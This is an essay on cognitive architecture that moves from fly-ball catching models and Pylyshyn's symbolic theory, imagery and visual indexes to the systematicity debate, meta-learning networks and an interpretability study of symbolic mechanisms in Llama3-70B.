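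For ordinary balls, prediction and both rules lead the fielder to the right place along similar paths, so it is hard to tell from watching people catch which they use. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, tested this with virtual balls. Their players wore head-mounted displays and ran in a space 40 feet (12 metres) square while the researchers recorded the positions of head and glove. Partway through some flights, the computer altered the ball's vertical motion so that it followed a path no real ball could take. This let the team work out how the players were trying to make the catch (Brown Alumni Magazine, *How to Catch a Fly Ball*, 2010).

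The three theories imply different reactions. Players who had predicted the landing point from the early part of the flight would run to the wrong place. Players who kept the image on a straight line would also have to change their sideways running, because that rule ties the upward and sideways movements together. Players who cancelled the ball's optical acceleration would only need to run further in or further back. The results agreed with the optical acceleration theory and conflicted with the other two. According to Brown University (2010), Warren saw this as evidence against the popular assumption that people have a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

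The experiment is good evidence against the idea that fielders predict the ball's path once and then run. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising the prediction, since they would then also react when the ball moved strangely.

### Rules that a calculation would choose

In 2016 Boris Belousov, Gerhard Neumann, Constantin Rothkopf and Jan Peters treated catching as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that finds the best sequence of actions for reaching a goal. Their simulated catcher has an internal model of how the ball moves, receives noisy observations of it, reacts after a delay, and runs so as to reach the ball with as little effort and error as possible. With enough time to watch the ball, the catcher's best behaviour resembled the rules in the literature, including Chapman's and the straight-line rule. When it could see the ball only briefly,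 or reacted slowly compared with the length of the flight, it ran to a predicted spot instead.

*Computational elements of natural vision*, an October 2025 review, presents this as an answer to a question the rules leave open, which is what makes people switch between rules of thumb if they have several. In the simulation, a single calculation produces the switching.

This is awkward for Warren's conclusion, because a catcher with a model of the ball in its head can behave as though it had none. But it doesn't show that people have such a model. McCarthy's distinction between competence and performance fits the case well. Belousov and his colleagues calculated what a good solution would be, and evolution or practice may have given fielders a simple habit that matches it, without anyone doing the calculation in their head. To find out whether fielders use the habit or the model, someone would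 have to find a situation in which the two would send them to different places.

### Does the fielder know about gravity?

A change in gravity could create such a situation. Chapman's rule does not use the value of g, whereas a fielder who predicts the landing has to assume one. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model of a fielder who makes predictions and keeps updating them, and tested it in virtual reality.

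The model estimates a ball's flight time from what the eye can measure. If you know how big the ball is, you can work out its distance from the angle it fills in your view. Multiplying this distance by the rate at which the ball's elevation angle is growing at launch gives its upward speed, and twice the upward speed divided by g is the time until it comes down. In the experiment the ball was a football 22 cm across and started 40 metres away. For a flight of 3.5 seconds, its elevation angle at first grows by 0.43 radians per second, which gives an upward speed of 17.2 m/s and, with normal gravity, the correct 3.5 seconds. If gravity is 10% stronger without the person knowing, a ball that stays up for 3.5 seconds has to start faster, and a person who assumes normal gravity will expect it to stay up for 3.85. They will also expect it to travel further, and so will tend to stay too far back.

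Aguado and López-Moliner analysed results from eleven people, who each completed 900 trials. They set gravity at the normal value or 10% above or below it, and varied the size of the ball by the same amounts. The ball always came down three metres from where the person started, in front or behind and to either side. It disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and people pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height.

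When gravity was stronger than normal, people moved away from the ball, as the predictive model implies, whereas a controller that only cancelled optical acceleration should have moved them forward. Giving that controller extra adjustable settings didn't fix this. The predictive model also fitted people's running speeds slightly better, accounting for 98% of the variation in sideways speed against 94% for the rival. But the predictive model missed an effect of gravity on sideways running.

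The model fitted best when normal gravity had a weight of only 0.19 and the simulated gravity 0.81. So people were mostly using the gravity of the virtual world, which they could apparently estimate from how the ball's image moved. For the final button press, when the ball was out of sight, a weight of about a half for each fitted better. People seem to rely more on what they already know when they can see less.

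This is the best evidence so far that fielders predict, but the task differed from baseball. Participants had to run only a few steps at most, caught nothing and got no feedback. Aguado and López-Moliner say that their model and the rule of cancelling optical acceleration are almost indistinguishable where gravity is constant, and that this is why the 2009 experiment could favour the rule. But in that experiment Fink and colleagues altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, so it is hard to describe gravity as constant. The obvious next test is to run both models on those physically impossible flights.

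Prediction also has an advantage in deciding whether to run at all, which Chapman's rule doesn't address. Whether a ball is catchable depends on the fielder's speed as well as on the ball, so catchability is an affordance in Gibson's sense. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) tried to extend the rule to this question by including how fast fielders can run and accelerate, and concluded that people don't judge catchability by cancelling optical acceleration. The question is easier to answer in the 2025 model, because dividing the distance to the landing point by the time left gives the speed the fielder needs. A fielder who knows roughly how fast they can run can then tell whether the ball is catchable.

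If people do it this way, they have a representation, an inner state that stands for a time and place in the near future. Aguado and López-Moliner are more cautious, and think the light may indicate the strength of gravity without the brain storing a value for it. Either way, the model doesn't need symbols in Pylyshyn's sense. Its quantities vary continuously as the fielder moves, and a network of neurons might settle on them without combining tokens according to rules. The fielder's body matters more on Chapman's rule, where running keeps the image rising steadily, than in the predictive model, where someone sitting in the stands could work out the landing point just as well.

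## Pylyshyn on mental images and tracked objects

Almost anyone can shut their eyes and picture the flight of a fly ball, though few could calculate the curve. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, used this example to ask what makes the imagined ball follow the right path. The mind may contain something like a picture, in which objects move according to built-in laws, or people may remember how balls fly and make the imagined one do the same. Pylyshyn thought the second explanation at least as plausible, since people can just as easily imagine a ball that sails off into the sky, or one that gets from the bat to the fence without passing through the places between.

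To decide between such explanations, a psychologist has to distinguish how a mind is built from what it knows. Pylyshyn's argument that minds are literally computers depends on the same distinction.

### Programs and the machine that runs them

Pylyshyn started from the fact that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. The search for the Holy Grail explains the journeys of King Arthur's knights even if there was no Grail. Something that doesn't exist can't cause a journey, so the cause must be a state of the knights that stands for the Grail. In his 1998 lecture *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn pointed out that computers already work like this. A medical program recommends a drug because it contains codes that represent a patient's symptoms, and the physical form of the codes causes the machine's behavior.

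Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, argued that we can correctly describe both people and computers as physical systems governed by rules that act on symbolic representations. He developed the argument in a 1984 book with the same title. According to Penguin Random House's summary, the book treats computation as "a literal empirical hypothesis" about the mind, not just a convenient metaphor.

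If the hypothesis is literal, a theory has to describe the method people use as well as predict what they do. A computer and a schoolchild both find that 17 × 24 is 408, but the computer uses binary numbers and operations that suit its circuits. Pylyshyn wanted theories to be strongly equivalent to a person, which means producing the same answers by the same method. He called a theory weakly equivalent if it produces the same answers, whatever its method.

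The methods a system can use depend on its basic operations and on how it stores and retrieves symbols. Pylyshyn called these fixed capacities its functional architecture. He gave the example of a pocket calculator. If it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds both equally fast, the cause is the procedure it follows. If its last digit is sometimes off by one, the cause is probably the size of the registers that hold its numbers. Register size is part of the architecture, since it limits every procedure the calculator runs and could be the same in a calculator built from quite different parts.

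Pylyshyn thought the most fundamental problem in cognitive science was identifying the mind's architecture. A theorist who can assume any architecture can make a model fit almost any data, so Pylyshyn wanted independent evidence for both the architecture and the procedure that runs on it.

Response times can provide some evidence about which procedure people use when several would give the same answers. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a few letters, then saw a single letter and pressed a button to show whether it was in the set. Each extra letter in the set added about the same amount of time, which suggests that people check the letters one by one, although it doesn't feel like a search. If they stopped on finding a match, a "yes" would need about half as many checks as a "no" on average, so each extra letter would slow down a "no" about twice as much as a "yes".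 Sternberg found that it slowed both equally, so people apparently check the whole set even after finding the letter. Researchers still disagreed about this interpretation when Pylyshyn described it.

### The box that sends pulses

We sometimes can't learn how a system works from a regular pattern in its behaviour. Pylyshyn imagined a sealed box that sends out long and short pulses. A pair of short pulses usually comes just before a single short one, and the order reverses only after two long-short pairs. An engineer could easily build a model that reproduces this pattern and still know nothing about the box. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, where two short pulses mean *i*, one short pulse means *e*, and two long-short pairs mean *c*, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French or German words instead, the pattern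 would disappear without any change to the wiring.

Pylyshyn proposed a similar test for people. We change someone's beliefs or goals and see whether the pattern in their behaviour changes in a way that makes sense given the new ones. If it does, the pattern is cognitively penetrable, and the explanation must mention what the person represents. If it doesn't, the pattern may come from the architecture.

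Understanding pronouns is penetrable. In "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it", most readers take "he" to be John. If they know that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it, they will probably take "he" to be Fred. Readers don't notice making an inference, but their interpretation changes as if they had made one. The mixing of coloured lights in the eye is not penetrable, since yellow and red light together look orange whatever we believe about them.

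Pylyshyn also used the test to mark the limits of symbolic explanation in psychology. Beliefs and goals can change what a penetrable process does, so we need representations to explain it. An impenetrable process may simply follow physical or biological laws. The symbolic theory could therefore accept something like the lawful responses to light that Gibson's followers described, as long as those responses did not count as thinking.

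*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1980) published the article with responses from 24 commentators, including Haugeland. The moods Haugeland had discussed two years earlier are a hard case for Pylyshyn's test. Good news can lift a person's melancholy because of what the news means, so the mood seems penetrable. But McCarthy's imaginary chemical could bring the melancholy back without changing any belief. If the mood changes how the person weighs every goal, it behaves more like part of the architecture than like another belief. Pylyshyn accepted that drugs can change the architecture, but by his definition a change of belief can't do so directly. He could answer, much as McCarthy had, that melancholy only affects which beliefs come to mind. Without such an answer, moods would count both as part of the architecture and as something outside it.

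### Scanning an imagined map

The debate over the test centred on mental images, because many psychologists thought these images showed that some thinking doesn't use symbols. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser asked people to memorise a map and then imagine it. Participants focused on one place in the image, heard the name of another, and pressed a button when they could "see" it. The further apart the two places were on the map, the longer people took.

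Most researchers concluded that a mental image itself contains distances that attention has to cross. This would be a serious problem for the symbolic theory. A symbol that means "five kilometres" needn't be any longer than one that means "five metres", so nothing in a symbolic code requires attention to take longer to move between places that are farther apart.

Pylyshyn (1981), in *The imagery debate*, explained the result by tacit knowledge, which people use but can't always put into words. On his account, participants in imagery experiments simulate what they think they would see. They know that looking across a larger part of a real map takes longer, so they make their imagined looking take longer too. Pylyshyn compared this to asking someone to imagine a performance of the Minute Waltz. If the imagined waltz didn't last about a minute, we would suspect the person hadn't done what we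 asked.

He and Liam Bannon tested this by changing the task. They showed people a real map with a light at each place, where one light went off as another came on. People then imagined the map and pressed a button whenever they could "see" the newly lit place. This time distance made no difference. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map, then another, and gave the compass direction from the second to the first. They had to consider the map from the second place, but nobody had asked them to imagine travelling there. Distance again had no effect on how long they took.

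These experiments show that people can get from one place to another in a mental image without crossing the space between, so the effect in the 1978 experiment is not a fixed feature of imagery. They don't show that images lack space. Someone using a real map can trace a road with a finger or look straight at another town, and the map has distances either way. A defender of mental pictures could say that Pylyshyn's participants did the equivalent of looking straight at the other town. But the scanning times would then no longer be evidence for mental pictures, and they had been some of the best evidence.

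Other researchers looked for scanning effects that tacit knowledge couldn't explain. Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan found that people often couldn't predict the results of imagery experiments. Pylyshyn replied that the relevant knowledge is of what things look like, which people can have without being able to predict experimental results. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker asked people whether an arrow pointed at a remembered dot. They took longer when the dot was further away, but they were also slow at the shortest distance, which they hadn't predicted. Pylyshyn thought a separate mechanism caused the slowness at short distances, perhaps crowding of attention. This is possible, but then tacit knowledge explains only part of the data.

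### Rotating figures and functional space

Mental rotation gave Pylyshyn more trouble. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of solid figures and asked whether each pair depicted the same object. The time people took rose in proportion to the angle between the two figures, as though they were turning one figure in their heads at a steady speed. In 1981 Pylyshyn wrote that changes to the instructions and the task could affect both scanning and rotation, and that both were therefore penetrable. By 2002 he thought that rotation was probably not penetrable.

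Pylyshyn still didn't accept that people rotate a mental picture. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter had recorded eye movements during the mental rotation task and found that people look back and forth between the figures, comparing distinctive parts. Pylyshyn's own experiments showed that the apparent speed of rotation depends on how complicated the figure is and on the comparison people have to make afterwards. If people were turning a rigid picture as a whole, a harder comparison at the end shouldn't slow the rotation. He suggested that people update the described orientation of a figure part by part, in small steps, because working memory can't handle a large turn all at once.

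This explanation is reasonable, but it shows that his test could count against mental pictures more easily than for them. He attributed a pattern to knowledge if beliefs changed it, as with scanning, and could still attribute it to some other part of the architecture, such as memory, if they didn't, as with rotation. He was right that a fixed pattern needn't come from pictures, but defenders of the picture theory needed some other kind of evidence to support it.

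Kosslyn also tried to avoid claiming that there are literal pictures in the head. He compared images to an array in a computer, which stores a picture as numbers in rows and columns. The memory cells needn't sit side by side in the machine, but the program treats some of them as neighbours. Kosslyn called this a "functional" space.

Pylyshyn replied that nothing in an array makes two cells neighbours. A program can read the cells in any order, and it passes through the cells "between" two others only if a programmer tells it to. The programmer could also tell it to go through every place named between "church" and "beach" in a list of sentences. So if an array takes longer to scan over greater distances, this is because someone decided that it should, and the same decision would work in a symbolic model. But if the mind contained a real surface, physics would explain why crossing it takes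 time. Pylyshyn concluded that the picture theory explains something only if it is literal.

Harnad described another problem with mental pictures in *Cohabitation*, a paper for a 2005 conference in Pylyshyn's honour. He recalled that the psychologist Donald Hebb used to ask students for the name of their third-grade teacher. If people say they picture her and then name her, we still need to know how they found the right picture and recognised her in it. If someone in the head looks at the picture, we have to explain how that person sees. Harnad noted that the same question arises for words in the head. But the chess program that Haugeland used as an example illustrates an answer for symbols, since it processes them with no little player inside it.

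### Looking for images in the brain

Kosslyn came to rely on evidence from the brain, which contains actual surfaces. The first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes is a distorted map of the retina, so neighbouring points in view activate neighbouring patches of the area. In 1995 Kosslyn and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that this area became active when people imagined objects with their eyes closed. The place of greatest activity shifted with the size of the imagined object, roughly as it does when people look at real objects. In 1999 they reported that magnetic stimulation of the area made people slower to answer questions about imagined stripes, which suggests that the area contributes to mental imagery.

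Pylyshyn thought that even if the findings from brain imaging were all correct, they didn't show that images are pictures in the brain. Activity in the visual cortex might accompany an image without being what the person consults to answer a question. He also argued that people's eyes and hands don't respond to imagined objects as they do to real ones. People can smoothly follow a slowly moving object with their eyes, and under some conditions even their own hand in the dark, but not an object they only imagine. When they reach for an imagined cup, their hand moves as it does when they mime, with a different peak speed and grip than when they reach for a cup they can see.

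Later evidence on where in the brain mental images occur is mixed. In 2021 Alfredo Spagna and colleagues combined the results of 46 brain-imaging studies and found no evidence that imagery activates the early visual areas, though it did activate a region further forward in the left temporal lobe. They also noted that people with damage confined to the back of the brain typically still have vivid images. Other researchers, who analyse patterns of activity instead of its overall level, have recovered information about imagined pictures from the early areas. Imagery can therefore affect these areas, but researchers still dispute whether people need them to imagine.

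Whether images are made of symbols also remains open. As a starting point, Pylyshyn defended the view that imagining uses the same kinds of representation as other thinking and differs only in being about how things look. He admitted that he didn't believe this in his "heart of hearts", but he complained that nobody had yet said clearly how imagining differs from other thinking.

### Following identical objects

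People often imagine things with their eyes open. Someone who "projects" the memorised map onto a wall might think of the church as at one speck and the beach as beside a corner. If they then look from the church to the beach, the time their eyes take depends on the real distance between those two spots. Because that distance is on the wall, the mind needs only some way to connect the thought of the church with a particular speck, not a picture.

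Pylyshyn had already proposed a mechanism for this, called a visual index. The main evidence came from an experiment he published with Ron Storm in 1988. Viewers saw ten identical crosses on a screen, and some of them flashed briefly to mark them as targets. All ten then moved about at random. Viewers had to track the targets to tell whether a later change happened to a target or to one of the other crosses. They could track up to five targets.

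If people tracked the targets by updating a stored list, which is the obvious explanation, they could start following the wrong cross without realising it. The crosses look the same, so the list could distinguish them only by position, and the positions soon become out of date. To update the list, attention would have to go to each stored position in turn, find the nearest cross and record its new position. Suppose each visit takes a tenth of a second. With five targets, half a second passes between visits to the same one, and in that time a cross moving at six degrees per second moves three degrees across the field of view. If another cross is now nearer to the old position, the viewer will follow that one instead.

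Pylyshyn and Storm chose the speeds and distances in their display with this in mind. Even with generous assumptions about how fast attention moves, they calculated that the list method would be right no more than about 40% of the time, but their viewers were right 87% of the time. This rules out a list that a single focus of attention updates item by item. A method that updates several positions at once remains possible, but it would need some way to stay with each cross as it moved, which is what Pylyshyn was trying to explain.

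Pylyshyn compared visual indexes to fingers. If you put a finger on each of several moving objects, you can keep track of them without knowing their colour or shape, or exactly where they are. You can then ask whether this one is to the left of that one. He called the indexes FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation". In his theory, an object gets an index when it stands out to the visual system, for example by flashing, and the index stays with it as it moves. The index works more like the word "this" than like the phrase "the red cup on the left", because it doesn't find its object by matching a description.

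In his 2000 article *Situating Vision in the World*, Pylyshyn argued that vision must have some such direct contact with things if it is to guide thought and action. Even a detailed description may fit two objects equally well, or stop fitting the right one when it moves, so it may not tell a person which object to reach for. In his 2007 book *Things and Places*, he argued that this contact is with objects, not locations, and that it comes before we apply any concept to them, so that a viewer can follow a cross before classifying it as one.

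Some later results don't fit the idea of a small, fixed supply of indexes very well. Pylyshyn and Leonard flashed a faint dot during the tracking task. People noticed it less often on a non-target than on a target or in the empty space between objects, which suggests that the visual system suppresses the non-targets. Because the non-targets move, the visual system must somehow keep up with them to suppress them, even though viewers can't say which is which. In 2007 George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri reported that people could follow as many as eight objects if they moved slowly enough. This suggests that tracking uses a limited resource, and that faster objects take more of it.

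### How much Pylyshyn conceded

Indexes connected Pylyshyn's theory, which otherwise consisted of symbols and rules, to the world. A viewer who can look at an object whenever they need to know something about it doesn't have to store a detailed description. Pylyshyn noted that projecting an image in this way takes little memory, because the spatial information stays in the scene. Philosophers would call this embedded thinking. He also wrote that symbols linked to visible things in this way could be what Barsalou meant by perceptual symbols, and that other psychologists seemed to mean the same thing by embodied or grounded symbols.

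This is a smaller concession than the most radical embodied theorists wanted. An index is still a representation, since it stands for an object and guides what the viewer does. Tracking doesn't require much of a body, since people can do it sitting still in front of a screen, and their eyes can provide the contact they need with the objects. Once an index is attached to an object, the viewer's thoughts about it, such as "this is a church" or "this is left of that", are symbolic on Pylyshyn's account.

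Michael Dawson, whose doctorate Pylyshyn supervised, argues in LibreTexts' *Chapter Overview* that the resulting theory of vision is a hybrid. In his view, it needs elements of embodied and neural-network theories as well as classical computation, even though Pylyshyn had published well-known criticisms of both rivals to the classical approach.

Harnad thought Pylyshyn had "quietly conceded" a more important point, that computation alone can't connect symbols with the things they are about. Harnad had named this the symbol grounding problem. He also asked whether thinking with indexes would still be computation. The rules of a formal system operate on symbols by their shape, which is arbitrary, but a causal connection ties an index to one particular thing.

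Some of this reasoning can remain formal. If this is left of that, and that is left of the other, then this is left of the other, whichever objects the indexes pick out. But the formal pattern no longer determines what a thought is about. Two viewers in identical inner states could look at different screens and each think "this one is a target", and one could be right and the other wrong. Pegs and dominoes are interchangeable because nothing outside the game matters to it, whereas the content of an indexed thought depends on objects outside the mind.

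Harnad also criticized how Pylyshyn separated cognitive from non-cognitive processes. He thought Pylyshyn had first denied that processes other than computation could explain anything about thinking, and then, when he could no longer defend this, had said that such processes weren't cognitive. If part of the brain really does rotate something continuously when people compare two figures, Harnad saw no reason not to call that rotation cognitive, though he doubted that the label mattered much.

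If Pylyshyn could exclude every process that doesn't use symbols, no discovery could count against his claim that cognition is computation. This is a more serious problem for a literal hypothesis than Harnad allows. Pylyshyn's test, whether beliefs affect a process, was supposed to prevent it, because we can apply the test before we know how the process works. A process that beliefs could redirect in a sensible way but that didn't manipulate symbols would be a counterexample. Indexes come close to being one, since people can choose which objects to follow. Pylyshyn could reply that the choice is cognitive but the mechanism that keeps track of a chosen object is part of the architecture. This reply would keep his hypothesis intact, but whenever thought is about something in view, his theory would depend on a process that doesn't work by rules and symbols.

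## Systematic thought: Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument for symbols

Pylyshyn's work on images mostly defended the symbolic theory against other people's evidence. He and Fodor made the best-known positive argument for the theory in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a response to a revival of neural networks. They were arguing against connectionism, the view that minds are networks of simple units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out a signal that depends on the total. The connections between units have different strengths, or weights, and the network learns by adjusting them.

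Both sides thought that minds contain representations. Both could also accept that people often follow no explicit rules, because a symbolic machine can have its rules wired in and needs to store only the symbols it works on. This weakens one of Dreyfus's objections, since a driver who never consults a rule might still be transforming symbols.

They disagreed about whether representations have parts. The inference from "it rained and it snowed" to "it rained" shows the difference. In a symbolic machine, the longer expression contains the shorter one, and a single rule, "write down the part before the *and*", works for every expression of that form. In the simplest kind of network, one node stands for "it rained and it snowed", another stands for "it rained", and activity in the first excites the second. A diagram of the network may label the nodes with those sentences, but only the labels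 have parts, and the network would run exactly the same without them.

### John loves the girl

The main argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Abilities to think come in clusters like this one, a fact that Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. Symbols explain it. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in different places, a mind that can build one has what it needs to build the other.
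4. Nodes without parts don't explain it. A network can have a node for one thought and lack a node for the other.
5. So minds have representations with parts, and processes that respond to how the parts fit together.
6. A network could have such representations and processes too, but it would then be a way of building a symbolic machine, and the symbolic theory would still describe the thinking.

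Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the network to someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn gave three companion arguments. One, from productivity, is that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and a finite brain could do this only by building them from parts. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the leading connectionists, doubted that people have this ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, because people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. But nobody ever understands more than a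 finite number of sentences, so a connectionist could reject the premise. Systematicity is a better starting point because it concerns short sentences that everyone understands.

The argument from compositionality concerns meaning. Understanding "John loves the girl" helps someone understand "the girl loves John" only if "loves" means the same in both. Likewise, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions, and they don't come in groups of related sentences as ordinary sentences do.

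People who can make one inference can also make others of the same form. Someone who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also conclude it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". A network of nodes without parts could draw the conclusion from lists of two or four people and fail on lists of three.

### Animals and bodily skills

The argument also creates a problem for people who think intelligence is mainly bodily skill. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals without language are systematic too. If you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they were "prepared to bet" that you can also teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Similarly, a person who can put a cup on a book can put a book on a cup without further practice. There would be no reason to expect this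 if skills were separate habits acquired one at a time, or stored patterns like Haugeland's holograms.

Many bodily skills, however, are not systematic. People who write well with one hand usually write badly with the other, and catching a ball has no counterpart in which the fielder and the ball change places. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for exceptions in animals, such as responses to a predator's shape, and expected a special explanation of why the shape matters to the animal. Gibson's followers would say that such explanations cover most of what animals do, and they may well be right about climbing snails and fly balls. But the more bodily skills they explain this way, the less those skills resemble the ability to think about John and the girl, and the harder it is to see how such skills could be the whole of intelligence.

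### Objections

Some critics think that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on examples, not experiments, and people do make mistakes when they combine familiar things in new ways. The usual reply is that the claim is about abilities. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, points out that someone who thinks humans walk dogs must be able to think that dogs walk humans, but needn't actually think it. That reply is fair, but if defenders attribute every failure to memory or inattention, no failure can count as evidence against the claim.

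Another objection is that thought gets its structure from public language. Queloz takes this partly from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who agreed that thoughts are structured but did not conclude that thinkers manipulate symbols. On Evans's account, someone who thinks that John is happy and then that Harry is happy uses the same ability twice, which we call having the concept of happiness. Queloz suggests that people acquire such abilities from their culture, and that natural language may be useful partly because it introduces a structure that we would otherwise lack. If so, the orderliness of thought would come from learning to speak and reason with others, and we wouldn't need an inner language to explain it.

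Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer with the example of the animal with the square and the triangle. Further evidence comes from a 1999 study in which Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds can learn simple rules such as ABA, where the third item in a sequence repeats the first, whatever the items are. Infants of that age can't talk, though they have heard a great deal of speech. Evans's account also leaves open how one ability combines with others, which is what symbols were supposed to explain.

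The most damaging objection is that the symbolic theory doesn't guarantee systematicity either. *Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction*, a 2014 article, makes this point against both camps. A symbolic mind could have three rules. A thought about love consists of a lover, LOVES and a beloved; the only possible lover is JOHN; the only possible beloved is THE GIRL. This mind could think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. To avoid this gap, the theorist has to put JOHN and THE GIRL in one category that can fill either place.

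Fodor and Pylyshyn did that, and they cited evidence from Steven Pinker that children never treat the two places as taking different kinds of phrase. But this discovery about children doesn't follow from the theory that minds use symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised connectionists for simply stipulating that all networks in brains happen to be systematic. They could still say that a symbolic theorist needs special assumptions to produce a gap, while we should expect gaps in a network of nodes without parts. So systematicity is evidence for symbols, but weaker evidence than they claimed.

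Finally, networks can use representations that have parts. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations. Paul Smolensky worked out one method in detail. It gives each thing and each role its own list of numbers, multiplies each thing's list by the list for its role, and adds up the results.

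Suppose John is (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved (0.8, −0.6). To represent "John loves the girl", the network stores two pairs of numbers:

- 0.6 × John + 0.8 × the girl = (3, 2)
- 0.8 × John − 0.6 × the girl = (−1, 1)

To find the lover, it computes 0.6 × (3, 2) + 0.8 × (−1, 1), which gives (1, 2), the vector for John. To find the beloved, it computes 0.8 × (3, 2) − 0.6 × (−1, 1), which gives (3, 1), the vector for the girl. Swapping John and the girl in the same recipe gives (2.6, 2.2) and (1.8, −0.4), which together represent "the girl loves John".

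None of the four stored numbers stands for John, since each one mixes John with the girl. Fodor and Pylyshyn had described symbolic expressions as literally containing their parts. These numbers don't contain John and the girl as separate parts, although the network can recover them. So a representation can fall between a node without parts and a string of symbols. Smolensky's method shows that a network *can* be systematic, but it doesn't explain why a network would be systematic if nobody designed it to be.

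### Dax, fep and kiki

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether training could make a network systematic. They first measured how systematic people are, using an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" means that the circle before it appears three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

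Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then worked out ten new instructions, some of them longer combinations of the words than they had seen. For example, the correct answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is four circles coloured blue, green, red and green. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time. With six colours to choose from, guessing would get a two-circle answer right 2.8% of the time.

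The network was a small transformer, the type used in today's language models. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each one, it had to work out the meanings of the words from a few examples and then combine them. They then tested it on the language that people had learned, which was not in the training set.

| | People | Network |
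|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Exactly right on longer answers than in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The similarity in the top row is partly by design, because the researchers mixed human-like errors into the training answers at roughly the rate people made them. When their best network gave its most likely answer instead of a randomly sampled one, it was right every time.

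Another test used instructions such as "walk twice". The training examples included "jump" only on its own, and the network then had to follow instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong. With Lake and Baroni's training method, the error rate was 0.22%. But the network got everything wrong on tests that required longer answers than those in training, and on tests of three new types of sentence structure.

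These results refute the claim that a standard network can't be systematic. They also support part of the 1988 argument, because transformers trained in the ordinary way failed, so the network's design didn't ensure success. The successful network became systematic by practicing on 100,000 artificial languages. Lake and Baroni think children may also become more systematic through practice, though not of this kind. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that successes like this one come from networks trained on data that symbolic systems generated. In this case, a program with explicit rules generated the training tasks. A defender of symbols can argue that the network absorbed its systematicity from symbols, much as Queloz thinks people absorb theirs from language.

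### Variables inside a language model

Nobody trained large language models specifically on invented grammars like these. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, to see how it handles an abstract rule. They used the same kind of rule Marcus had used with infants. The model saw two complete examples and one unfinished one, such as "fox cup fox, pen hat pen, tin oak", and had to supply "tin". In other cases the rule was ABB, where the third word repeats the second. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together. It was right 95% of the time.

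Yang and colleagues concluded that the model does this in three stages. Each stage depends on attention heads, components that pick out relevant earlier words and carry information forward from them.

1. In the early layers, heads at the third word of an example find the earlier word that matches it. They pass on the place of that word in the example, and mostly leave out which word it is. For "fox cup fox", the result amounts to "same as the first".
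2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at these results and predict that the missing word will also be "same as the first".
3. In the late layers, heads look up which word comes first in the unfinished example, and find "tin".

To test this, the researchers swapped activity between the prompt above and "cup fox fox, hat pen pen, oak tin". The second prompt follows the rule ABB instead of ABA, but the answer is still "tin" and the third word of each complete example is the same. If a head carries only the identity of words, copying its activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make no difference. If it carries their role, the model should treat the ABA prompt as ABB and answer "oak".

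The researchers measured how far each swap moved the model towards the new answer. Suppose the model scores "tin" at 9 and "oak" at 4 before the swap, and "tin" at 6 and "oak" at 8 after it. The score for "oak" minus the score for "tin" has risen from −5 to 2, so the effect is 7. Only a fairly small number of heads had large effects, and they were in the layers and at the positions that the three-stage account implies. The researchers identified the late heads that fetch the actual word with a second kind of swap, which kept the rule but exchanged the two words in the unfinished example.

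Yang and colleagues also switched off heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off heads in the same layers that had the smallest effects, they had to remove almost all of them to cause the same drop. So the model does use these heads, though this doesn't show that every system that learns the rule must have something similar.

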